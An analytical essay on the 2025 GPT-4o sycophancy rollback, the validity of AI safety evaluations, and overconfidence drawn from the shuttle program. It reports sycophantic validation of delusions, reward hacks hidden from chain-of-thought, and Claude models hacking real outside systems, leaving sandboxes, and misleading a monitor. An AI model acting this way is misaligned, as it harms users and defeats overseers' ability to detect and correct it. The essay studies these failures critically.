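The update combined changes involving user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data, among others. In its May 2 review, OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial individually. One of them added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes also reward agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

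An invented example shows how changes that seem harmless separately can cause harm together. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the model can answer with criticism or praise. The primary signal scores the criticism 0.8 and the praise 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal has 15% of the weight, the criticism still scores higher overall, by 0.755 to 0.63. If three changes each shift 15% of the weight toward approval, the praise scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.665. Engineers who tested each change separately would see no problem, but the combined update would train the model to flatter. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights, and changes to memory or data would act less directly.

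Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that OpenAI trained a second model to predict users' ratings, and that GPT-4o then learned too easily how to get high scores from it. He also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Raters who didn't write the prompt have less reason to enjoy praise for, say, a business plan it describes.

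### The evidence before launch

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. They report that engineers created many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. The version that performed best in A/B tests became known among staff as HH. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

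OpenAI's offline evaluations, which it runs without live users, also generally looked good. None of the evaluations it used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. A basic test would not have been hard to build. The Model Spec requires the facts in an answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question, so a tester could ask a question neutrally, ask it again with a mistaken opinion attached, and count how often the answer changes. Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

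Accounts differ on what the expert testers reported. OpenAI writes that some of them said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing. The Times describes a more specific complaint from the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

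Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal test results. OpenAI also admits that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. But if the three employees are right, the company's review makes the warning sound vaguer than it was. Either way, OpenAI dismissed a warning, because it weighed the testers' doubts and launched anyway.

### Why the numbers won

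OpenAI recalls asking whether it should withhold an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". This put the burden of proof on the testers. Lambert estimates that the company had hundreds of signals to check before a release, and nearly all of them looked strong. He argues that AI researchers spend their careers improving measurable scores, so they trust those scores more than a gut feeling. New models also often seem odd in ways that are hard to describe, which makes testers doubt their own impressions.

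Good scores, however many, are poor evidence against sycophancy if none of the tests measures it. Suppose, using invented rates, that 5% of updates are seriously sycophantic, and that 95% of the sycophantic updates and 90% of the sound ones do well in A/B tests. A good A/B result then leaves the chance of sycophancy at about 5%, because users like both kinds of update. Suppose also that testers, judging independently, feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 10% of sound ones. If they feel uneasy about an update that did well in A/B tests, the chance of sycophancy rises to 25%. In this example, the testers' vague impression is much better evidence about sycophancy than the A/B result.

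Commercial goals may also have given the A/B result more weight. By April 2025, the share of people who came back to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company watches this figure because it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Lambert rejects the suspicion that OpenAI made the model sycophantic on purpose. He writes that, for the people who train chatbots' behavior, user retention is not "remotely on their radar". That could be true of the trainers even if the company then picked the version that brought the most people back. The reporting supports such a choice better than it supports a plan to flatter users.

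### Harm that users enjoy

An A/B test of short-term approval measures whether people like an answer soon after reading it. If a person with a psychotic disorder says they have decided to stop taking medication and the chatbot praises the decision, that person may click thumbs-up. A relapse could follow weeks later, after the test has ended, and the rating would still count in the new version's favor. The test also doesn't collect ratings from other people affected by an answer, such as a relative the chatbot encourages the user to break with.

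Serious harm is also too rare for a small test to detect. In a later sample of conversations, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. In a test with 10,000 people in each group, that would be about seven people in each. If the new version doubled the number to 14, the difference could still be due to chance. In any case, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

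Frequent use is also weak evidence that a chatbot is good for people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the fall of 2024, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed over 4,000 ChatGPT users and had 981 recruits use the chatbot every day for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often, so the study does not prove that heavy use hurt them. But it gave OpenAI a reason not to treat a rising return rate as proof that ChatGPT was helping people.

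### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users quickly complained about the flattery. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Other answers were alarming. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), one user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

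By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the May 2 review, it called the launch "the wrong call".

OpenAI promised that problems such as deception, hallucination and an unsuitable personality could now block a launch, and that it would act on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch reviews, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish each update's known limitations. These commitments address the April mistake directly, but OpenAI did not specify how uneasy testers would have to be to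 stop a release.

### What reporters and plaintiffs added

OpenAI's leaders received a warning from outside the company in March, the month before the update. Altman and others got emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to colleagues and asked them to investigate.

The emails concerned earlier versions of GPT-4o, and the rollback restored one of them, a version released in late March that staff called GG. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those updates included GG. OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, adds that OpenAI had trained updates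 to GPT-4o on users' choices between millions of pairs of answers. User approval had therefore shaped the model through these choices as well as the thumbs ratings.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital, and three died. Some of the people might have had a crisis without the chatbot, and not all the cases happened during the few days when HH was available.

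The lawsuits have the same timing problem, and their claims remain allegations. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), Lines alleges that by March 2025, before the update, GPT-4o had confirmed his belief that he was Jesus Christ. In Tech Justice Law's *A.Brooks AMENDED OpenAI Complaint* (2025), Allan Brooks alleges that ChatGPT induced delusions in May, after the rollback. In Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), Kristie Carrier alleges that GPT-4o encouraged the suicidal thoughts of her daughter Alice, who died in July. Her lawyers describe the April update by citing a sycophantic reply from April 21, three days before the release began. If true, these allegations are evidence against GPT-4o over many months, not only against HH.

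On June 12, 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). The records could show what the testers wrote and who approved the launch, two of the questions Georgetown Law had listed as open. In October, eight states sued, alleging that OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust by reinforcing their delusions. OpenAI answered that no system can be perfect and that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

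### Whether the changes held

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in place of GPT-4o. GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Nina Vasan, whose Stanford lab helped compare the two models, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

User approval still influenced OpenAI's decisions. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

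OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models had improved and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. According to a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by To Vima, people briefed on the decision said another reason was that officials had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reported that it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy.

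OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best public evidence that bad behavior can now block a launch. But the formal tests supported the researchers in that case, so it does not show whether OpenAI would keep its harder promise to hold back a model that worries its testers when the metrics look good.

### Is a quick rollback enough?

Lambert considers the April episode a simple training and evaluation error and thinks OpenAI responded very well. The update was out for about three and a half days. OpenAI argues that its evaluations cannot predict every problem and that real-world use helps reveal subtle changes in tone. This is a good defense when the harm is minor and obvious. Someone who receives absurd praise for their idea for a soggy cereal cafe can laugh at it, complain and get a better answer the following week.

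A rollback cannot undo a suicide or a relapse that began when someone stopped taking medication. Such outcomes may be very rare, but ChatGPT had a great many users. If a faulty update led one user in a million to make a dangerous decision, there would be 500 such decisions among 500 million users.

A rollback also requires someone to notice the fault. Users caught HH because its flattery was blatant. OpenAI had left GG, whose flattery was less conspicuous, in place for a month before HH and then returned to it. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

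Withdrawing a model also becomes harder as people grow attached to it. OpenAI could drop HH easily because it was only days old and the most vocal users hated it. When the company tried to retire GPT-4o that August, users protested until it reversed the decision, and it kept the model for another six months. Removing GPT-4o could also do harm, since one user credits it with talking him out of a suicide attempt.

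OpenAI could have taken its testers seriously without canceling the update. It could have kept HH in the small A/B test for another week while the Model Behavior team read a sample of conversations about health and relationships. The drawback would have been a short delay to an update that OpenAI had expected to be "fairly subtle".

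## What safety evaluations of frontier models measure

Although the GPT-4o update did well in OpenAI's launch evaluations, none of them measured sycophancy. That gap was easy to see once users complained, but a test that has the right name and measures something else is harder to notice.

Construct validity is how well a test score supports claims about the property the test is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Safety evaluations have the same problem, because an evaluator has to turn an abstract property like harmlessness into scorable tasks.

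*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) divides a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, into the property it is meant to measure, a task and a scoring rule. In the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the property is multi-step reasoning, the task is to solve grade-school word problems, and an answer counts only if it matches the correct one exactly. A model that had seen the questions during training could repeat the answers without reasoning, and one that reasoned correctly could lose marks for using the wrong format.

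Evaluators can check whether the tasks cover every important part of the property being measured. The invented company's refusal test fails this check because it leaves out long jobs. Evaluators can also compare scores with later behavior or with other tests. A valid test should agree with other tests of the same property (convergent validity) without simply reproducing the results of tests of different properties (discriminant validity).

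### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Keyword searches and automatic screening reduced these to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 that introduced a new language-model benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each.

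| Feature of the benchmark or its paper | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines the property it measures | 78.2% |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the papers gave no evidence that their benchmark measured the property it was meant to measure. Among the papers that defined the property, 47.8% used a contested definition. Definitions were often contested in benchmarks for alignment, so two tests of "harmlessness" may measure different things.

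Reporting scores without statistics can also mislead people who compare models. Suppose one model answers safely on 170 of 200 questions and another on 176. The second scores three percentage points higher, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between two equally safe models more than a third of the time.

The review's percentages are less exact than they look, because when two experts judged the same paper, their agreement averaged about 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A benchmark can also be valid even if its paper doesn't argue that it is. And the review covers conference papers, while developers often use their own tests to decide whether to release a model.

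### Safety scores that follow capability

An earlier study, *Safetywashing* (2024), tested discriminant validity directly by comparing dozens of chat models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability and the computing power used to train them. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. A developer could therefore make a model more capable, watch its safety score rise and present the result as progress on safety.

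Suppose a benchmark tests whether a model can identify the less harmful of two described actions. A more capable model will understand the descriptions better and score higher, even if it behaves no more safely when it acts. If the correlation between this score and capability is 0.9, capability statistically accounts for 81% (0.9 squared) of the variance in scores between models. Only the other 19% could reflect a safety property unrelated to capability, and some of that will be random error.

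A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability, because some abilities make a model safer. For example, a chatbot that knows more medicine may give less dangerous advice. *Safetywashing* points out that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. Randomly drawn scores would also have no correlation with capability.

The study is now mainly of historical interest, because the models it tested are long out of date and many newer evaluations examine what agents do instead of how chatbots answer questions. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) has since applied the ideas of convergent and discriminant validity to 56 benchmarks. Scores on some newer safety tests clearly depend on more than capability. In a simulated hacking exercise that Anthropic ran in 2026, its model Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs. The more capable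 Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%, and the older Opus 4.6 in 21%.

### When a model suspects a test

Even a test with the right tasks can mislead because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This recognition does not distort the result if the model would have acted the same way without it, but evaluators usually cannot tell whether it would have.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases where it suspects a test and in 11% of all others. If it suspects a test in 90% of an evaluation's cases, its misbehavior rate in the evaluation will be 2%. If it suspects a test in only 5% of cases in real use, its rate there will be about 10.5%. The evaluators would have correctly measured the model's behavior in the evaluation but underestimated its misbehavior rate in real use by a factor of about five.

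The error can also be in the other direction. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, whenever a model did something severely harmful, it had written that at least part of the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as a simulation in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but dismissed the people it met as bots or actors.

The models were right that they were in a simulation, so their behavior might overstate what they would do to real people. Anthropic says it is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world. But a model that attacks only targets it believes are fake is still unsafe if it can mistake a real target for a fake one.

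Evaluators can check a model's chain of thought for signs that it suspects it is being tested. This is also a proxy, because the chain of thought doesn't include everything that affects the model's behavior. If a new version mentions tests half as often, it may suspect them less often, or its suspicions may just appear less often in its chain of thought.

### Google's training run

Google ran into the same problem when it measured cheating. Models in training sometimes find reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing what the developers wanted. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, separate from any product, that had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results.

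| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| How often terms related to hacking appeared | fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | rose by 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The first figure counts words. Someone who saw only that figure might think the model was cheating less than half as often as before, but the solutions suggest it was cheating more.

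The last figure is a share of the hacks, not of all the model's answers. Suppose training began with 1,000 hacks and their number rose by 26%, as the signs of hacking in the solutions did. The hacks the model didn't mention would roughly quadruple, from 112 to about 459, while those it mentioned would fall by only 10%, from 888 to about 801. On these assumptions, the 61% drop came mostly from the model using fewer such terms per hack, rather than from it openly discussing fewer hacks. The calculation is rough because a suspicious feature in a solution does not prove that the model cheated.

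Google also examined a comparable run in which the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. In that run, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The runs were small, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a large model.

These results help explain why developers want to keep the reasoning out of the reward. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* calls the chain of thought "a very useful tool that is worth preserving" and describes a tentative industry consensus on its importance. But leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not be enough to preserve it. According to *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, when researchers penalized a model's final answers for admitting a certain kind of cheating, the admission disappeared from its reasoning too.

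Developers may also learn about such a problem only after release. Cheng writes that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has unusually strong control over what it writes in its chain of thought. Nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark for that ability did not exist yet.

### What Anthropic's audits missed

Missing tests also mattered in four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. Anthropic had found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth case. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts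 and found no others as severe.

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside partner, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a secret. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic had switched off the safeguards against hacking.

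| Model | What it did | How it described its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | As parts of a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into outside systems, then stopped when it realized they were real | At first, as parts of a replica of the internet |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloading user data and deleting records | As a real company that belonged to the exercise |
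| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system and read one person's information, after repeatedly trying to abandon the task | As part of the exercise |

Anthropic has studied the first three incidents in depth and attributes them to tendencies toward biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, where it keeps pursuing a task even though this could cause harm.

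Anthropic had already found milder forms of both in its audits. Claude Fable 5 had rationalized price-fixing in a business evaluation after calling it unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had recklessly searched for users' credentials. But the company had not been tracking biased reasoning closely, and its pre-release audits did not reveal that misbehavior this severe was possible.

Anthropic explains that it had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and had no intended solution within the permitted limits. In terms of construct validity, its audits covered the right tendencies but not a situation that brought them out strongly. This explanation is plausible, and Anthropic admits that other gaps probably remain.

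The explanation is incomplete because these exercises were part of the company's regular testing before release. The incident with Opus 4.6 took place in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August, even though the evidence was in the records of one of its own tests. The score in a capture-the-flag exercise measures whether a model can find the secret, not whom it attacked along the way.

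Anthropic also misread the evidence at first. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

Two experiments with Mythos 5 support the change. In the first, researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for only about 1% of its actions. In the second, researchers replayed the moment when the model committed to publishing the package. Adding signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it went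 ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. It gave up its original approach only when the researchers inserted an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet.

Mythos 5's statements that it was in a simulation were a poor guide to the evidence and to its actions. They also misled an automatic monitor that Anthropic tested on the transcript. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions with access to the model's reasoning and about 50% without it. The same monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's incident if that model had not written about the harm it had done. Because a model's reasoning can either help or mislead a monitor, there is reason to check its actions separately.

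All of this is Anthropic's assessment of its own models, and language models graded much of the evidence. The company has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. The agreement initially covers eight weeks and gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### What evaluations have caught

Evaluations have changed what companies release. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than Claude Sonnet 4, after tests that included the company's first detailed alignment assessment. Internal tests contributed to OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers also find problems in models after release. A July 2026 study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes cases in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring other AI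 systems.

Incidents have also led to better tests. Anthropic has added three simulated scenarios to its standard pre-release checks. The first is a capture-the-flag exercise with no permitted solution. The second gives a model ordinary software work that it cannot finish without leaving its sandbox, and the third is a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face.

| Share of runs with the harmful behavior | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
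|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful action in capture-the-flag | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Attempt to leave the sandbox | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Attack on the simulated Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A row of zeros could mean that the models are safe or that the test cannot detect the behavior. To tell which, Anthropic ran the same scenario on a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to cheat, and that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs. The zeros are therefore evidence about this simplified attack, but not about every attack a model might invent.

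The other percentages are better for comparing models than for predicting how often they will do harm. Anthropic's automatic auditor is designed to provoke bad behavior, and nobody knows how often customers set impossible tasks like these. A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave a much lower rate. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that agents built on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The two tests used different tasks and counted different things, so neither rate can be taken as the general rate of misbehavior.

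Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the evaluators in that government test, which took place in late July, had deliberately given the models internet access. Mythos 5 invented identities to get malicious code into a real software project. A second organization had thus found the same model attacking outsiders, which is evidence that the problem lay partly in the model and not only in one badly configured exercise.

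There is less evidence that evaluations predict behavior in use. In its early audits, Anthropic anticipated the kinds of misbehavior seen in the incidents but not their severity. Mythos 5 did by far the worst of eight models in Anthropic's new capture-the-flag scenario, which fits the incidents, but Anthropic designed the scenario after the incidents occurred. The sandbox test results fit less well, because the worst, 70%, came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not involved in any of the four incidents. Four incidents are too few to judge such rankings, and which models got online depended partly on which ones happened to run in the faulty exercises.

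The incidents also took place during testing, where the models had instructions to hack something and ran without the usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, and it calls designing evaluations that represent ordinary use an open research problem. To measure their progress, developers could forecast before each release how many times per million tasks the model will exceed its permissions, then compare the forecast with an audit of a random sample of real work. Several accurate forecasts in a row would give a company much better reason to trust the next one.

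## Overconfidence: what a record without disaster proves

Without a reliable forecast of how often a system will fail, people tend to rely on its record. NASA's managers did this in January 1986, after 24 shuttle flights without a loss. A clean record is some evidence of safety, and a short calculation shows how much.

### What 24 safe flights proved

Suppose every flight has the same chance *p* of ending in disaster, and no flight affects another. The chance of *n* safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, *n* safe flights in a row would be less than 5% likely. The bound is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

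For 24 flights, 3/*n* is 12.5%, and the exact bound is 11.7%. Taken alone, the shuttle's record was therefore compatible with losing one flight in every eight or nine, a higher rate than most people would have guessed.

Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Presidential Commission's report, compares NASA engineers' and managers' estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. The working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, Feynman pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. To establish that rate from flights alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 consecutive flights without a loss.

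The 24 safe flights did little to settle the disagreement. Such a run had a 79% chance at the engineers' rate and was almost certain at the managers' rate. Someone who first thought the two figures equally likely should have been only 56% confident in the managers' figure after those flights. The Challenger accident was far more informative, because a loss on the 25th flight was nearly 800 times as likely at the engineers' rate as at the managers'. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about one in 68.

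Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had used a longer record than the shuttle's own. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 4%. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and that with people aboard "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

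Engineers did not all agree with one another either, as their estimates for the shuttle's main engines show.

| Source of the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a failed mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Feynman, counting only undiscovered faults | at least 1 in 500 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
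| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman reasoned from failures instead of successes. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, which is equal to 500 missions for one engine.

A clean record also depends on what people count as a failure. The Federal Aviation Administration counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. NASA had found cracks in many blades of the shuttle's fuel pumps, but it came to count only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman conceded that the cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them. The evidence for this was three engines that had run for a long time with a few cracked blades.

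### Why the rule of three suits AI badly

The calculation is valid only if the system and its surroundings stay the same. Even the shuttle did not fully meet that condition, since Challenger's last launch took place in colder weather than any before it. AI developers replace the system every few months and often give the new one wider access.

Suppose a company has released 30 models without a serious incident. The 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of one is about 10% per release. But if only the last two models could work overnight with access to customers' files, only those two releases tested the dangers of such work, and the upper bound for those dangers is 78%. The other 28 releases are some evidence that the company's staff are careful, but almost no evidence about harm that the older models were unable to do.

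Counting tasks instead of releases makes the record look much longer. If a model completes 10 million tasks without serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of such harm is 3 in 10 million tasks. But if customers then give it 100 million tasks, that bound still allows 30 serious incidents. The tasks are also not independent, because every copy of a model has the same faults. One unusual situation, such as a misconfigured network, can affect thousands of copies on the same day. The agents that attacked Hugging Face even helped one another.

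A clean record is also only as reliable as the company's ability to detect failures. If a company detects only one serious incident in four, 300 uses without a detected incident support an upper bound of 4% on the incident rate, instead of 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outside system during a test in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover this until August, so for seven months the test appeared to have gone without incident.

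### Near misses that look like successes

Near misses could correct this overconfidence, because they are usually more common than disasters. Feynman argued that if the real risk is not tiny, problems and near failures will appear within a reasonable number of flights, and that NASA had seen plenty of both. But people often treat a near miss as a success.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants gave similar ratings after a success and a near miss, even though the near miss had avoided failure only by luck. Their ratings after a failure were significantly different.

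In one further experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants data about failures and gave some of them an extra paragraph about near misses. Those who got the extra paragraph were more likely to choose the riskier option.

The researchers found that participants who made that choice felt less at risk, but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A person can therefore report the same probability as before and still act less carefully. The choice could have been reasonable if they had decided failure was less likely, since a system that keeps surviving probably is somewhat safer.

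The participants were judging imaginary projects, so the experiments do not show how large the effect is when lives or careers depend on the decision. Some participants were NASA staff, which makes inexperience a less likely explanation for the result. NASA's behavior is also consistent with it. strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* compares two launches on which the shuttle's fuel tank shed foam. After Atlantis lost a piece in 2002 and came home safely, NASA did little to investigate. After foam destroyed Columbia the next year, investigators reviewed 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. Much of what they learned about NASA's handling of foam would have been available after the Atlantis flight.

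People do not always take a near miss as reassurance. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people underestimate later danger when they see near misses as disasters that did not occur, but seeing them as disasters that almost happened has the opposite effect. Leaders can influence which view people take. A later study of NASA, described in BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, found that people recognized near misses more often when leaders emphasized safety and the importance of the project.

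In May 2026, OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet without permission, with no known harm to anyone outside. They could have described this as agents escaping and almost attacking someone, or as agents escaping and doing nothing serious. Both would have fit what they knew, but the first would have been a much better reason to stop the tests.

### Fewer reports before each disaster

When people stop regarding an event as abnormal, they also stop reporting it. Sedlar and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which Dillon, Rogers, Madsen and Tinsley charted the anomalies staff reported on shuttle missions before and after both accidents. Staff reported far more anomalies on early missions than on the missions that preceded the disasters. To a manager who saw only the totals, the shuttle would have seemed to be getting safer as each accident approached.

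Part of the decline may have been real. Engineers find and repair a new machine's early faults, and serious failures of the main engines fell from 13 in the first half of their running time to three in the second. But Dillon and her co-authors thought the reports had probably declined because people had come to accept the anomalies, not because engineers had resolved them. O-ring damage, for example, became more frequent while the booster project stopped classing it as an anomaly. However, one well-documented fault does not establish how much of the decline had the same cause.

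NASA could have told the two explanations apart by having inspectors check every returning shuttle against a fixed list of defects, whether or not anyone still considered them abnormal. AI companies can run such checks more easily because they can keep transcripts and search them again, as Anthropic did in 2026.

### What organizations learn from success and failure

A long run of successes might still make an organization safer if its staff learned from each one. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai tested this in *Failing to Learn?* (2010), using more than 4,600 orbital launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organizations with past failures were less likely to fail later than those with none on record.

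The researchers also estimated that organizations kept 89% of the knowledge they gained from failures after a year, but only 34% of what they gained from successes, according to strategy+business. If those rates stayed constant, organizations would lose half of what they learned from a failure in about six years, and half of what they learned from a success in less than eight months. Lessons from failures last longer because people investigate failures, write down the causes and assign responsibility. A study of airlines, summarized by the Georgetown McDonough School of Business, found that decision-makers tend to settle into their existing routines after a success and look less for improvements.

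These percentages are less reliable than they look. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* examines a common method that predicts each result from the numbers of past successes and failures, and lists Madsen and Desai's study among those that use it. The paper reports a test of the method on random data in which every event had a 1% chance of failure and nobody learned anything. The results still showed strong, statistically significant signs that failures made later failures less likely and successes made them more likely.

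The error comes from how the method counts events. Between one failure and the next, the number of past successes rises while the number of past failures stays the same, and each such stretch ends in a failure by definition. Failure therefore appears to tend to follow accumulated successes, even if every result was a coin toss. To fit the overall failure rate, the method must then estimate that past failures make later ones less likely.

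The paper also used a better method on about 111,600 American liver transplants to test whether a patient's death within a day affected the next patient at the same hospital. If surgeons learned from the death, the next patient should have been safer, but that patient's risk of dying within a day was about 0.7 percentage points higher. The average risk was about 1.1%. The estimate is imprecise, and a hospital going through a bad period could produce the same pattern, but the result gives no evidence of learning. The paper does not conclude that organizations never learn from failure. Madsen and Desai's model also differs in its details, which may reduce the problem.

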